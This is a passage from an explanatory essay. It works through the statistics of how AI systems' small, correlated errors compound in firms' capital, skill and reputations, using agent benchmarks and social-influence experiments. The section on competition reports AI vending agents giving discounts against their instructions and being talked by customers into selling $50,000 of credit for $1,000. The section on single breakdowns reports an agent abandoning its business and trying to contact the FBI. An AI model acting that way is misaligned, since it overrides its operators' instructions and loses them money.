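These quirks may be small. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), the estimates of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, mostly agreed with those of human researchers. The exceptions depended on both the agent and the topic. For example, Claude Code's estimates covered a narrower range than the humans' on housing and health, but Codex's didn't.

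To see what a small quirk does to a stock, let B be the bias in one slice. Across slices, B averages zero and has a standard deviation of s. After t decisions, the error in that slice's stock is

t·B + e1 + e2 + … + et,

where the e's are independent noise with standard deviation σ. The quirk and the noise are unrelated, so their variances add:

variance across stocks = s²t² + σ²t.

The two terms are equal when t = (σ/s)², which is 100 decisions if s = 0.1 and σ = 1. The quirk is a tenth the size of the noise in any one decision, but after 100 decisions its term is the larger of the two.

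| Decisions (t) | Spread from noise alone | Spread from quirk alone | Both together | Both, with the quirk redrawn every 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 100 | 105 | 44.7 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 141 |

The last column allows for new models. Suppose that a developer replaces the model every L periods and that each new model has its own unrelated quirk. Over t periods a slice then meets t/L different biases and keeps each for L periods. Each contributes a variance of s²L², so together they contribute

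(t/L) · s²L² = s²Lt.

This grows in proportion to t, as noise does, so replacing the model makes the quirk behave like noise that changes only when the model does. In the chain, with noise of £100, a quirk of £10 and a permanent stock, the spread after 400 weeks would be about £4,500 if the model never changed. With a new model each year, it would be about £2,500, compared with £2,000 from noise alone.

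Forgetting also limits a quirk less than it limits noise. If a stock keeps a fraction a of its value each period, a quirk that adds a constant error b each period levels off at b/(1−a). For equipment that loses a tenth of its value each year, a quirk of only £10 a week levels off near £4,900, compared with £1,570 for noise of £100 a week.

Estimating s, the missing number, would require measuring a model's signed error separately for many users, with enough cases from each to average out the noise. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives a rough equivalent by topic, with a lean towards "yes" that ran from 0.07 on geopolitics to 0.25 on technology. But with only 24 technology questions, luck alone could move that topic's average by about 0.08, so much of the variation between topics could be chance.

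### Bias takes hold before it shows

A bias of b outgrows noise after (σ/b)² decisions, and an owner who watches only one stock will notice it much later. After t decisions, the average error is uncertain by σ/√t, its standard error. By a common rule of thumb, an average counts as different from zero if it is at least two standard errors away. A bias reaches that point when

b = 2σ/√t, or t = 4·(σ/b)².

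So detecting the bias takes four times as long as the bias takes to outgrow the noise. By then, the bias has added twice as much to the stock as the noise typically has. Even then, the owner has only a 50% chance of detecting it, because the measured average will fall below the true bias half the time by chance.

For a seaside branch with a quirk of £10 a week and noise of £100, the quirk equals one standard error after 100 weeks and two after 400, or nearly eight years. By then the quirk has put £4,000 too much into equipment. If the chain switches to a new model every year, the owner of a single branch will almost never gather enough evidence against any one model.

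The chain's head office can do much better, because a hundred seaside branches with independent noise produce 400 branch-weeks of data in a month. But it has to think of grouping the seaside branches together, because a quirk that depends on summer trade won't show up if the office sorts branches by size or region. It also has to know what each branch should have spent, which takes a better judge than the model.

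### Copies of one model

A chain stays close to plan if its branches' errors are independent, but copies of one model may not make independent errors. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two copies. Adding N errors and squaring the total gives N terms that average σ² and N(N−1) cross terms that average rσ². Dividing by N² gives

variance of the average = σ²·(r + (1−r)/N).

When r = 0, the variance of the average is σ²/N, and when r = 1, it is σ² however many copies there are. For values of r in between, adding copies shrinks only the (1 − r)σ²/N term, so the variance never falls below rσ².

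If a thousand branches each have noise of £100 and r = 0.25, the average error per branch has a standard deviation of about £50, compared with £3 if the branches were independent. Over the whole chain, that is about £50,000 in a typical week instead of about £3,200. Dividing σ² by the variance of the average gives N/(1 + (N−1)r), the number of independent decisions whose average would be equally noisy, which is about four here.

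The experiments of Hägele and colleagues give an idea of r for copies that face the same question. Each copy's error is the model's bias on that question, which all copies share, plus scatter of its own. If those biases average zero over many questions, then for squared errors

r = bias² / (bias² + variance),

which is 1 minus variance's share of the error. If variance makes up 60% of a model's error, its copies have a correlation of 0.4. That makes inconsistent answers good news for a chain, because scatter is the part that averages out across branches. Real branches face different cases, so their correlation would usually be lower, and it would depend on how alike the cases are.

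Copies can also become more alike by reading each other's work. In trial runs, some of Gao and Xiao's agents found and copied other agents' output, so the researchers isolated the agents. Written reviews by other AI agents barely changed the spread of the estimates. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports greatly reduced the spread, mostly because the agents imitated them. This agreement raises r without making the answers more accurate.

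### Different models, same mistakes

A firm could try to lower r by using models from several companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different such models are. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the public leaderboard Helm, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from Hugging Face's public leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

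When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models agreed more if they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also agreed more, even when their companies and designs were different. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions they both missed.

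This makes it less likely that a new model will replace an old quirk with an independent one. If successive models share part of a quirk, the accumulated error from that part keeps growing in proportion to time.

An agreement rate isn't a correlation, so 60% can't go into the formula as r = 0.6. The rate also depends on the questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that some wrong answers attract nearly every model. Such an answer would explain why unrelated models agree, but their errors would still coincide. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

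Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. They then simulated a market in which every firm picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people independently, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would have got none. Some of that gap is appropriate, since good judges ought to agree about who is unqualified, but the rest comes from shared mistakes.

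Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured r directly, and with newer models. They asked models to judge which of two responses was better, marked each judgment right or wrong, and correlated the errors. These are their results for 400 pairs of responses:

| Group of judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation (r) | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
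|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges built from five small open models | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| The six Gemini, GPT, Claude and Grok models together | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| Those six plus five small open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from different companies, but together they count for little more than one independent judge, because when one is wrong the others tend to be wrong too. Pooling judgments can't remove the part of the variance equal to rσ², where r is the correlation between the judges' errors and σ² is the accuracy times the error rate for right-or-wrong judgments. This shared variance is about 0.04 for both the three leading models and the ten small ones, even though the leading models are wrong much less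 often.

Hossain and colleagues found that the correlation between the leading models hardly changed when they controlled for each pair's difficulty for the small models, but their experiment doesn't identify the cause. Mixing strong and weak models gave the most independent evidence, but the group of three had the most accurate majority vote. Independence therefore helps little if it comes from adding poor judges.

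*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between language models and another kind of AI judge. The correlation persisted when the researchers switched to the vendors' higher-tier models.

Some reported correlations overstate how much models share the same flaws. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of its three models, which would make them equivalent to 1.18 independent forecasters. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. Suppose that half of all events happen and that each forecaster says 50%, give or take an independent 10 points. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.96, even though the forecasters share no flaw. If a thousand firms bet on the same event, they will lose together, but only because they share the outcome, so the correlation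 wouldn't carry over to firms with different bets. The résumé study has a milder form of this problem. It measures every model against the same human ratings, so any mistake in those ratings looks like a mistake that all the models share.

Some pairs of models err more independently than others. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared ten models on 62 tasks. In one group, how far the models strayed on each task had an average correlation of 0.90, while the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. A firm that wants independent errors therefore has to measure them on its own kind of case, because using models from different makers doesn't guarantee independence.

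The evidence for actual institutions is much thinner. In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, Meng and Chen (2026) used American fund holdings between 2013 and 2024 to estimate how much noise AI-using investors share. They estimated the weight on shared noise in their model at about 0.60. If shared and individual noise are equally large, the correlation between two investors' errors is then 0.60², or 0.36. They inferred the weight from how widely returns varied among institutions they classed as AI users. They did not observe any AI system's errors, and funds can hold similar shares for many other reasons.

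## Capital: money, inventory and skill

A firm's capital grows out of its own profits, so a bad decision usually costs a percentage of what the firm has. If the shop holds £10,000 of equipment and goods, choosing the wrong products might cost it 5% of that, or £500. Once the shop has grown to £100,000, the same mistake across all its shelves costs £5,000. The earlier arithmetic added an error of about £100 each week whatever the shop's size, but when profits are reinvested, each error multiplies the shop's capital by a factor, which is 0.95 for a 5% loss.

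### Errors that multiply

In the simplest fair case, an AI system's decisions multiply the shop's capital by 1.2 or 0.8 each period, with equal chance. The average of 1.2 and 0.8 is 1, so the expected capital never changes. But a gain and a loss, in either order, leave 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of the starting capital, because the shop needs a 25% gain to make up for a 20% loss and each gain is only 20%.

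After 100 periods, the middle history has 50 gains and 50 losses, so the median capital is

0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.13

of the start. The mean is still exactly 1, because a few lucky histories hold it up. A shop with 60 gains and 40 losses has 7.5 times its starting capital. Only 2.8% of histories have 60 gains or more, but they account for over half of the expected capital. A shop needs at least 56 gains to finish ahead, which happens about 14% of the time.

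Taking logarithms turns the multiplication back into addition, so the √n rule applies again. Each period adds either 0.182 or −0.223 to the natural logarithm of the shop's capital. These steps average −0.020 and have a standard deviation of 0.203, so after t periods the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.203·√t. After 100 periods that is 2.03, so a history one standard deviation above the median has 7.6 times the median capital.

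The spread in pounds grows faster than √t. It equals √(1.04ᵗ − 1) times the starting capital, which is 0.69 times after ten periods and 7.0 times after 100. If the same errors were added instead of multiplied, these multiples would be 0.63 and 2.0.

The size of the error matters a great deal:

| Gain or loss each period | Median capital after 100 periods | One standard deviation below and above the median | Chance of finishing ahead |
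|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.80 to 1.20 | 46% |
| 5% | 0.88 | 0.53 to 1.46 | 38% |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.22 to 1.65 | 31% |
| 20% | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.99 | 14% |

For small errors of size s, the median falls behind the mean by about s²/2 per period, so halving the error cuts this gap by three-quarters. An AI system that makes errors of 2% of the shop's capital each week does little harm over two years.

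Steady growth doesn't help here, although it made added errors shrink relative to the stock. If the shop's capital also grows by 3% each period, the mean and the median are both multiplied by 1.03¹⁰⁰, so the median is still 0.13 of the mean.

### Luck among equally able investors

Fargione, Lehman and Polasky (2011), in *Entrepreneurs, Chance, and the Deterministic Concentration of Wealth*, studied how compounding luck affects a whole population. In their model, every entrepreneur starts with the same capital and ability. Each year they reinvest everything and earn a random return from the same distribution, and a good year doesn't make the next one more likely to be good.

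If σ is the standard deviation of the yearly returns, the logarithms of people's wealth have a spread of σ√t after t years. The share of all wealth held by the richest 1% is then

share = Φ(σ√t − 2.33),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x, and 2.33 is the value that only 1% of draws exceed. As t grows, the share approaches 100%. The same happens for any other top fraction, however small. The average return doesn't appear in the formula, so wealth concentrates in growing, stagnant and shrinking economies alike.

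With σ = 0.3, the richest 1% hold about 42% of the wealth after 50 years and 91% after 150. (Fargione and colleagues report roughly these figures for a variance of 0.3, but their formula gives them only if 0.3 is the standard deviation.) With σ = 0.05, reaching 42% would take 1,800 years. So luck can concentrate wealth without any difference in skill, but whether it does so within a lifetime depends on how widely returns vary.

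The researchers then made the model more realistic. Booms and recessions made no difference, because they affect everyone in the same year. Splitting each estate between two heirs every 80 years or so barely slowed the concentration, since it halves small fortunes as well as large ones. New arrivals with average wealth slowed it slightly, while new arrivals with little wealth sped it up. Wealth also concentrated faster when entrepreneurs who had done well were more likely to do well again.

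A tax on large inheritances stopped wealth from concentrating further. It applied only to wealth above a cutoff, which in the example affected the richest 0.1%, and the proceeds went to the whole population. Concentration levelled off, at a higher level when returns varied more. A tax like this works because it takes a larger percentage from the people who are furthest ahead, which reduces the ratio between their wealth and everyone else's. Taking an equal percentage from everyone would leave that ratio unchanged.

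Fargione and colleagues also report that their model's distribution fits American wealth in 1995 better than Pareto's law, the traditional formula. The fit is weak evidence that luck produced the distribution of wealth, because other processes can generate the same curve.

Wealth can concentrate even when no one expects their share to grow. *A Simple Mechanism Causing Wealth Concentration* models people who take each chance to trade with a probability equal to their share of total wealth. Everyone's expected share stays the same from one round to the next, but in the simulations wealth became concentrated from every starting distribution tested.

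Neither model involves AI, but both would apply to AI-run firms if the AI systems' decisions made returns vary enough. Running the same system repeatedly can help measure this variation.

### Fifteen runs of a vending business

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents run a simulated business with 20 vending machines for 180 days. Each agent started with 40,000 yuan, chose and priced the products, ordered stock for a shared warehouse and paid for every visit to refill a machine. The final score was cash plus the cost of all unexpired stock. Five models each ran the business three times, from the same start and with the same random seed.

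For comparison, the researchers ran a fixed set of stock-control rules under three different seeds.

| Who ran the business | Mean final net assets (thousand yuan) | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 34 | 11% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 17 | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 27 | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11 | 11% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42 | 46% |
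| Fixed rules | 209 | 2.3 | 1.1% |

Three runs are enough to rank some of the models. All three GPT-6.1 Sol runs beat the fixed rules, and none of the other twelve runs did. But three runs are too few to estimate the spread precisely. If results follow a bell curve, a measured standard deviation of 34 has a 95% confidence interval of 18 to 214. Kimi K3's measured standard deviation is four times GPT-6.1 Sol's, but two models with the same true spread would differ by at least that much about one time in nine.

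The difference between the models and the fixed rules is harder to attribute to chance. Every model's relative spread was at least ten times that of the rules, and two equally erratic operators would show a tenfold gap only about 2% of the time.

Even with a shared seed, the agents could have faced different customers. The simulator draws each day's sales at random from probabilities that depend on which products are on the shelves and their prices. Once two runs stock different products, their sales draws differ too, so some of the spread comes from luck with customers. The effect of this luck is probably small, since entirely new draws changed the fixed rules' result by only about 1%. But an agent might amplify it, for instance by dropping a good product after one slow week.

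Shi and colleagues plot net assets over time only as an average of each model's three runs, so their plots can't show whether the spread between runs widened as √t. The final figures give some evidence. GPT-6.1 Sol gained about 1,500 yuan a day on average, and its final net assets had a standard deviation of about 34,000 yuan across runs after 180 days. If the runs differed only through independent daily errors, each day's error would need a standard deviation of about 34,000/√180, or 2,500 yuan, which is more than the average daily gain. For Kimi K3, that standard deviation would need to be about 11 times the daily gain.

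A persistent difference can produce the same spread as independent daily luck while being much smaller. If one GPT-6.1 Sol run earns 190 yuan a day more than another, the gap after 180 days is about 34,000 yuan. So the runs probably settled on different ways of running the business and kept to them, which makes the spread grow nearly in proportion to time. This resembles the quirks that differ between a model's users, except that these differ between runs of the same model. The fixed rules gain about 940 yuan a day, and independent daily luck of about 170 yuan is enough to explain the spread between their runs.

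Shi and colleagues describe agents repeating their mistakes. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times between days 136 and 169, although some had no sales in that time. GLM-5.3-Flash tried four impossible restocking orders on day 163, corrected them, and tried the same four again on day 168. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such repetition is. *MerchantBench* (2026), a test in which agents run an online shop, also found that repeated runs of the same set-up differed widely in how many orders they took and how much they earned per order.

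Errors compound only weakly in AutoVend. Each machine holds at most 200 items, so after the early weeks an agent has few uses for extra profit, which accumulates as cash. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly late in the period than early on. Compounding is more visible in *CEO-Bench* (2026), where the agent runs a simulated software company and can spend on product development and new customers. Claude Fable 5's best run turned $1 million into $12.6 million, but that doesn't show how much results varied between runs.

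### Single breakdowns

Runs of the same older agent often ended far apart because one of them collapsed. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave early-2025 models $500 and a single simulated vending machine, and charged them $2 a day. A run ended early if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, but its worst run sold nothing and ended with $476.

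In its shortest run, the agent treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so its attempts to fill the machine failed. It then decided to close the business, saw that it was still being charged the daily fee, and tried to contact the FBI. Every model had some runs that went off course like this, and those runs rarely recovered. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when these failures happened and when the agent's working memory filled up.

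Many small independent errors would produce one cluster of outcomes around the middle, while breakdowns produce two. *AhaBench* (2026) reports two clusters in a newer model, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. In the standard setting, three of the model's five runs lost money and then recovered, while the other two went bankrupt and did not recover.

The agents' own behaviour can cause such failures even without any luck in the market. In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) had 18 models run online stores for a simulated year, five times each. Customers and suppliers followed fixed rules, and only the wording of the suppliers' messages varied between runs. Four of the models still went bankrupt in some runs but not others.

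*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in a simulated export business built from real supplier data. Losses were common even among recent models. Overall, 51% of runs lost money, and only four models kept their starting capital in every run.

Averages can hide large differences between runs. According to Epoch AI, Vending-Bench 2, a harder version of the vending test that lasts a full simulated year, scores each model by its average over five runs. *CEO-Bench* cites an average of about $5,700 for Claude Fable 5, from a starting balance of $500. That average could come from five similar years or from three very good years and two bankruptcies.

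Distinguishing √t growth from faster growth would take many more runs. Between day 45 and day 180, independent errors should double the spread, and persistent differences should quadruple it. With five runs, a measured standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.35 to 1.7 times the true one, so comparing the estimates from the two dates can't reliably distinguish doubling from quadrupling. The indirect evidence favours persistent differences and breakdowns over a steady build-up of small errors. A trading account would be a purer test, because an agent can reinvest all of its capital every day.

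### Skill as capital

Skill is a stock too, since practice adds to it and disuse wears it away. In Huang and Vishnoi (2026), *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, a mathematical model follows someone who does some tasks alone and hands the rest to an AI system. It tracks the person's skill θ (theta), from 0 to 1, and the share of tasks p that the person delegates. With A for the AI's skill, they change at these rates:

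rate of change of θ = θ(1−θ) · [(1−p)(1−θ) − Δpθ]

rate of change of p = κp(1−p) · [(1−θ)² − (1−A)²]

In the first equation, (1−p)(1−θ) is learning, which is fastest when the person does most tasks alone and has a lot left to learn. The term Δpθ is the skill lost through delegation, at a rate set by Δ. In the second equation, (1−θ)² and (1−A)² measure how far the person's work and the AI's work fall short. The person delegates more when the AI does better than the person and less when it does worse, at a speed set by κ. The factors in front of the brackets keep θ and p between 0 and 1.

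If the person always delegates the same share, skill settles at the same level wherever it started, so the effects of early luck fade. If the person adjusts the share to results, they can end up in either of two stable states, doing everything alone with full skill or delegating everything with no skill left. Which state they reach depends on which side of a boundary they start.

With the paper's default values (A = 0.5, Δ = 2, κ = 3), the boundary passes through the point where skill is 0.5 and the delegated share is one-third. Suppose two shop managers are both exactly as good as the AI at deciding what to order, but one delegates 30% of the decisions and the other 36%. The first gets slightly more practice, becomes better than the AI and so delegates less, which brings more practice still. The second becomes worse than the AI and delegates more, so the two managers end up at opposite extremes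 after starting six percentage points apart.

Huang and Vishnoi tested this by adding random, zero-mean errors to the comparison between the person's work and the AI's, then simulating many histories from each starting point. An example of such an error is when a manager happens to see the AI make several mistakes in its first week and so relies on it less than its true quality warrants. Nearly all starting points led to the same end state as before, and the odds of reaching each end state changed sharply around the boundary.

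Moderate noise rarely changes the outcome because the model pushes people away from the boundary. If a person's distance from it grows by a factor g each period, the distance after t periods is

gᵗ · (starting distance + e1/g + e2/g² + e3/g³ + …).

When retention is above 1, each error matters less than the one before, because the person is further from the boundary by the time it arrives. Even an endless series of errors therefore adds up to a limited random shift in the starting point. If retention is exactly 1, every error counts fully, and their sum eventually outweighs any head start.

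At the paper's default values, including a noise level of 0.1, that shift has a standard deviation of about 0.08 in the delegated share, based on an approximation near the boundary. Noise can easily decide the outcome for a manager with a skill of 0.5 whose delegated share starts between about 25% and 41%, but it almost never does for one who starts at 10% or 60%. The order of errors also matters, because an equally good tenth week may come too late to undo the effect of a bad first week.

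Noise has less effect on the outcome when the AI system is better. As A rises, the boundary moves down, so more starting points lead to the low-skill state. As A approaches 1, nearly all of them do, and luck matters only for people who delegate almost nothing.

Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to describe possible kinds of outcome and have not fitted it to real people. Its two end states are extreme partly because of simplifying assumptions. In a version where people also learn from studying the AI's work, they keep some skill even in the low-skill state. Low skill also does less harm if the AI is always available and its work is good, though people without the skill may struggle to tell when the work is bad.

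### Depreciation, competition, diversification and bankruptcy

Depreciation limits added errors but does much less to limit multiplied ones. If all equipment loses a tenth of its value each year, a shop with twice as much capital as its neighbour will still have twice as much afterwards. The ratio falls only if the larger shop grows more slowly, for instance because its best locations are already taken. Suppose such limits remove a tenth of the gap in logarithms each period. With gains and losses of 20%, the spread of the logarithm levels off at 0.46, a factor of about 1.6, instead of growing without limit.

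Expiry also removes bad stock without returning the money spent on it. In AutoVend, products expire after 30 or 90 days, so an agent that orders too many snacks soon loses the excess, but its cash stays lower. For skill, depreciation helps cause the divergence. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, if disuse didn't erode skill (Δ = 0), anyone who kept doing some of the work alone would eventually reach full skill.

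Competition can protect customers, who can buy elsewhere, from a firm's errors, but it doesn't protect the firm. It can even turn zero-mean errors into one-sided losses. If an AI system prices half the firm's goods 10% too high and half 10% too low, customers will mostly buy the underpriced ones.

Real vending machines offer an extreme case of customers taking advantage of errors. Andon Labs, which also created Vending-Bench, placed seven machines run by AI agents in offices and described the results in its *Safety Report* (2025). Together the machines sold more than $14,000 of goods, but no agent made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. The agents tended to put pleasing customers ahead of profit and gave discounts against instructions. One customer got an agent to sell him $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. The agent later cancelled orders from that promotion, so the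 final loss may have been less than $49,000. Many of the customers worked at AI or technology companies and were trying to fool the agents, which would happen less often in an ordinary shop.

Diversification works well if the errors are independent and the owner keeps rebalancing. Suppose the owner splits the capital equally between ten shops, each of which independently gains or loses 20% per period, and divides it equally again after every period. The median after 100 periods rises from 0.13 of the starting capital to about 0.82. If the shops run on copies of one model whose errors have a correlation of 0.25, the median reaches only about 0.52. Without rebalancing, the luckiest shop comes to hold most of the capital, and the owner again depends on the luck of one shop. Fargione and colleagues make the same point about whole economies. As wealth concentrates, growth depends on fewer independent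 businesses, and the most likely growth rate falls.

Bankruptcy stops an AI system from losing more of a firm's money, and if the owner's liability is limited, it also caps the owner's loss. But it also prevents the firm from recovering losses that would have been temporary. Claude Fable 5's best *CEO-Bench* run had lost 37% of its cash by day 30, before its cash grew more than twelvefold. A company that followed the same plan but started with only $350,000 would have run out of cash before the month ended.

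Bankruptcy also distorts the record. In the *AhaBench* runs, three AI-run firms recovered and two closed, so a survey of the firms still trading would include only the three that recovered. AutoVend avoids this problem by letting cash go below zero without ending the run, so its averages include every bad run. But this means it can't show how often an ordinary firm, which has to pay rent and repay a lender, would have failed during the run.

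## Reputation: when early ratings shape later ones

Old errors stay in a firm's capital because it is a total, but a reputation is often an average, such as a freelancer's star rating, and independent errors tend to cancel out in an average. Suppose a designer's work deserves four stars and each client is equally likely to give three or five. The standard deviation of the designer's average is half a star after four jobs and a tenth of a star after 100. The average is a stock because it carries over from job to job, but each new rating dilutes the old ones. A lucky extra star on the first job raises the ten-job average by a tenth of a star and the 100-job average by a hundredth.

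This works only if the designer keeps getting jobs and each client ignores the existing rating when giving a new one. Many online markets meet neither condition, because clients use the current score to decide whom to hire and see it before they give their own.

The hiring rule alone can do damage, as when a shop gives one job a week to one of two equally good designers, always the one with the higher average rating. After each has done one job, half the time one has a five and the other a three. The shop then hires the designer with the five every week. Her later ratings pull her average down towards four, but the five keeps it above three. The other designer is never hired again, so no later ratings correct the three.

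The first designer's score settles at the right value, but the second's stays a star too low, so the errors in the two scores don't average zero even though clients' errors still do. When a rule stops the collection of ratings for people with low scores, later ratings correct scores that started too high, but scores that started too low stay that way.

### The Pólya urn

The Pólya urn is a simple model of how success leads to more success. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it along with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. If each colour stands for a designer and each draw for a job, a designer's chance of getting the next job equals their share of the balls in the urn.

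The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of red on the second draw is 2/3. The chance of two reds is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two blues have the same chance, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. With two tosses of a fair coin, the chance of one head and one tail would be 1/2.

This flatness continues however many draws there are. Take any particular sequence of n draws with k reds. The reds contribute the numerators 1, 2, …, k, the blues contribute 1, 2, …, n−k, and the denominators are 2, 3, …, n+1, so whatever the order of the colours

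chance of the sequence = k!(n−k)! / (n+1)!

There are n!/(k!(n−k)!) such sequences, and multiplying that number by the probability of each sequence gives 1/(n+1) for every value of k. After 100 draws, 95 reds are as likely as 50. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so there is a 20% chance that one colour ends up with more than 90% of the balls.

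Neither colour has any built-in advantage. On average, a draw leaves the share of red where it was, so the share moves by zero-mean steps, as a random walk does. But the steps get smaller. When the urn holds m balls, drawing a red ball instead of a blue one makes a difference of 1/(m+1) to the share, which is a third for the first draw and about a hundredth for the hundredth. From an even split, the standard deviation of the final share is

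1 / (2√(m+1)),

or 0.29 at the start.

| Draws so far | Difference the latest draw made to the share | Remaining standard deviation from an even split | Typical gap between the colours, in balls | Same gap for a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.14 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.05 | 58 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 578 | 32 |

Each colour's share of the urn settles towards a fixed value that depends most on the first few draws, unlike a random walk, which never settles and in which each step counts equally. The number of balls by which one colour leads grows much faster than in the random walk, because a lead makes further draws of that colour more likely. If one colour is ahead by D balls in an urn of m, the next draw widens the gap by D/m on average, so the gap has a retention of 1 + 1/m, which falls towards 1 as the urn fills. Because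 this push weakens, the share can settle anywhere, whereas the steady push in Huang and Vishnoi's model of delegated skill drives people to one of two extremes.

An early draw matters less when the urn already holds more balls. Starting with ten balls of each colour instead of one reduces the standard deviation of the final share from 0.29 to 0.11. A bad rating should therefore do the most harm to someone with no record.

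Real clients sometimes choose independently. Suppose a fraction f of choices follow the crowd and the rest split evenly between the two designers. An early lead in share then fades roughly in proportion to m^−(1−f), where m is the number of jobs. If nobody follows the crowd, the lead halves whenever the number of jobs doubles, which is ordinary dilution. If half of choices follow it, halving the lead takes four times as many jobs, and if nine-tenths do, it takes about a thousand times as many. A little independent judgement eventually removes the effect of early luck, but few freelancers will work long enough to benefit.

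### Eight histories of one music market

Testing this on people requires running the same market more than once, as Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They recruited 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants chose songs to listen to, rated them and could download them. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided everyone else at random between eight "worlds", where participants also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song, with every count starting at zero.

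The first version of the experiment showed the songs in a grid in random positions, and the second showed them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top.

In both versions, all eight worlds had a wider gap between popular and unpopular songs than the group without download counts. A song's share of downloads also differed more from world to world than it did between random halves of that group, so chance differences in who took part can't explain the extra variation. Both effects were larger in the second version, perhaps partly because its column was sorted and people look at the top of a list first. An AI system that gives a recruiter a ranked list of candidates presents them in the same way.

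Unlike in the urn, quality had some effect on the outcome. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who saw no counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs of middling quality varied most in rank. The researchers expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where people see advertising and reviews and can tell each other what they like.

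### False votes and unearned successes

Early leads in the music market arose on their own. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) instead introduced errors whose direction they knew, by giving some new comments on a news site a single arbitrary up-vote or down-vote. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. Of these, 4,049 received a false up-vote and 1,942 a false down-vote, according to a press account in Observatório da Imprensa.

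The first reader of a comment with a false up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up, and such comments finished with scores 25% higher than untouched ones. False down-votes attracted some further down-votes, but the extra up-votes they prompted outweighed these. In a blog post about the experiment, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) describes the result as path dependence in ratings.

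So errors that average zero when they occur can still leave a bias in the record. If a faulty system gave false up-votes and down-votes in equal numbers, and readers fully corrected the false down-votes, the affected comments would end up with scores 12.5% too high on average. For the two designers the bias went the other way, and only the low score persisted. Readers can still see a comment with a low score and vote on it, whereas a client who avoids a designer with a low rating never finds out that the rating was wrong.

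Which way ratings lean may also depend on the site. Duncan Watts, one of the researchers behind the music experiment, suggested to MIT News that a generally positive mood among the site's users could explain why they corrected only the down-votes. Herding appeared in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those on economics, IT, general news or "fun".

Van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014), in *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*, tested whether luck attracts money and effort as well as votes. On Kickstarter, a fundraising site, they donated to 100 projects chosen at random from 200 new ones. Yong (2014), in *On Privilege and Luck, or Why Success Breeds Success*, reports that 70% of those projects attracted other donors, compared with 39% of the rest. (The State University of New York, where van de Rijt worked, gives the second figure as 35%.)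 The researchers also added a dozen signatures to 100 of 200 online petitions, which Yong reports were more likely than the others to do well afterwards. Product reviews that got a random "very helpful" rating were still ahead two weeks later, and Wikipedia editors who got a random award had more awards than equally productive peers three months later.

In a second Kickstarter test, 32% of projects given no initial donation went on to attract funding, compared with 74% of those given one donation and 87% of those given four. The first donation raised the share by 42 points and the next three together by only 13, much as the first draws from an urn change its mix the most. Some of the effect may not come from reputation, since a donation also brings a project closer to its target.

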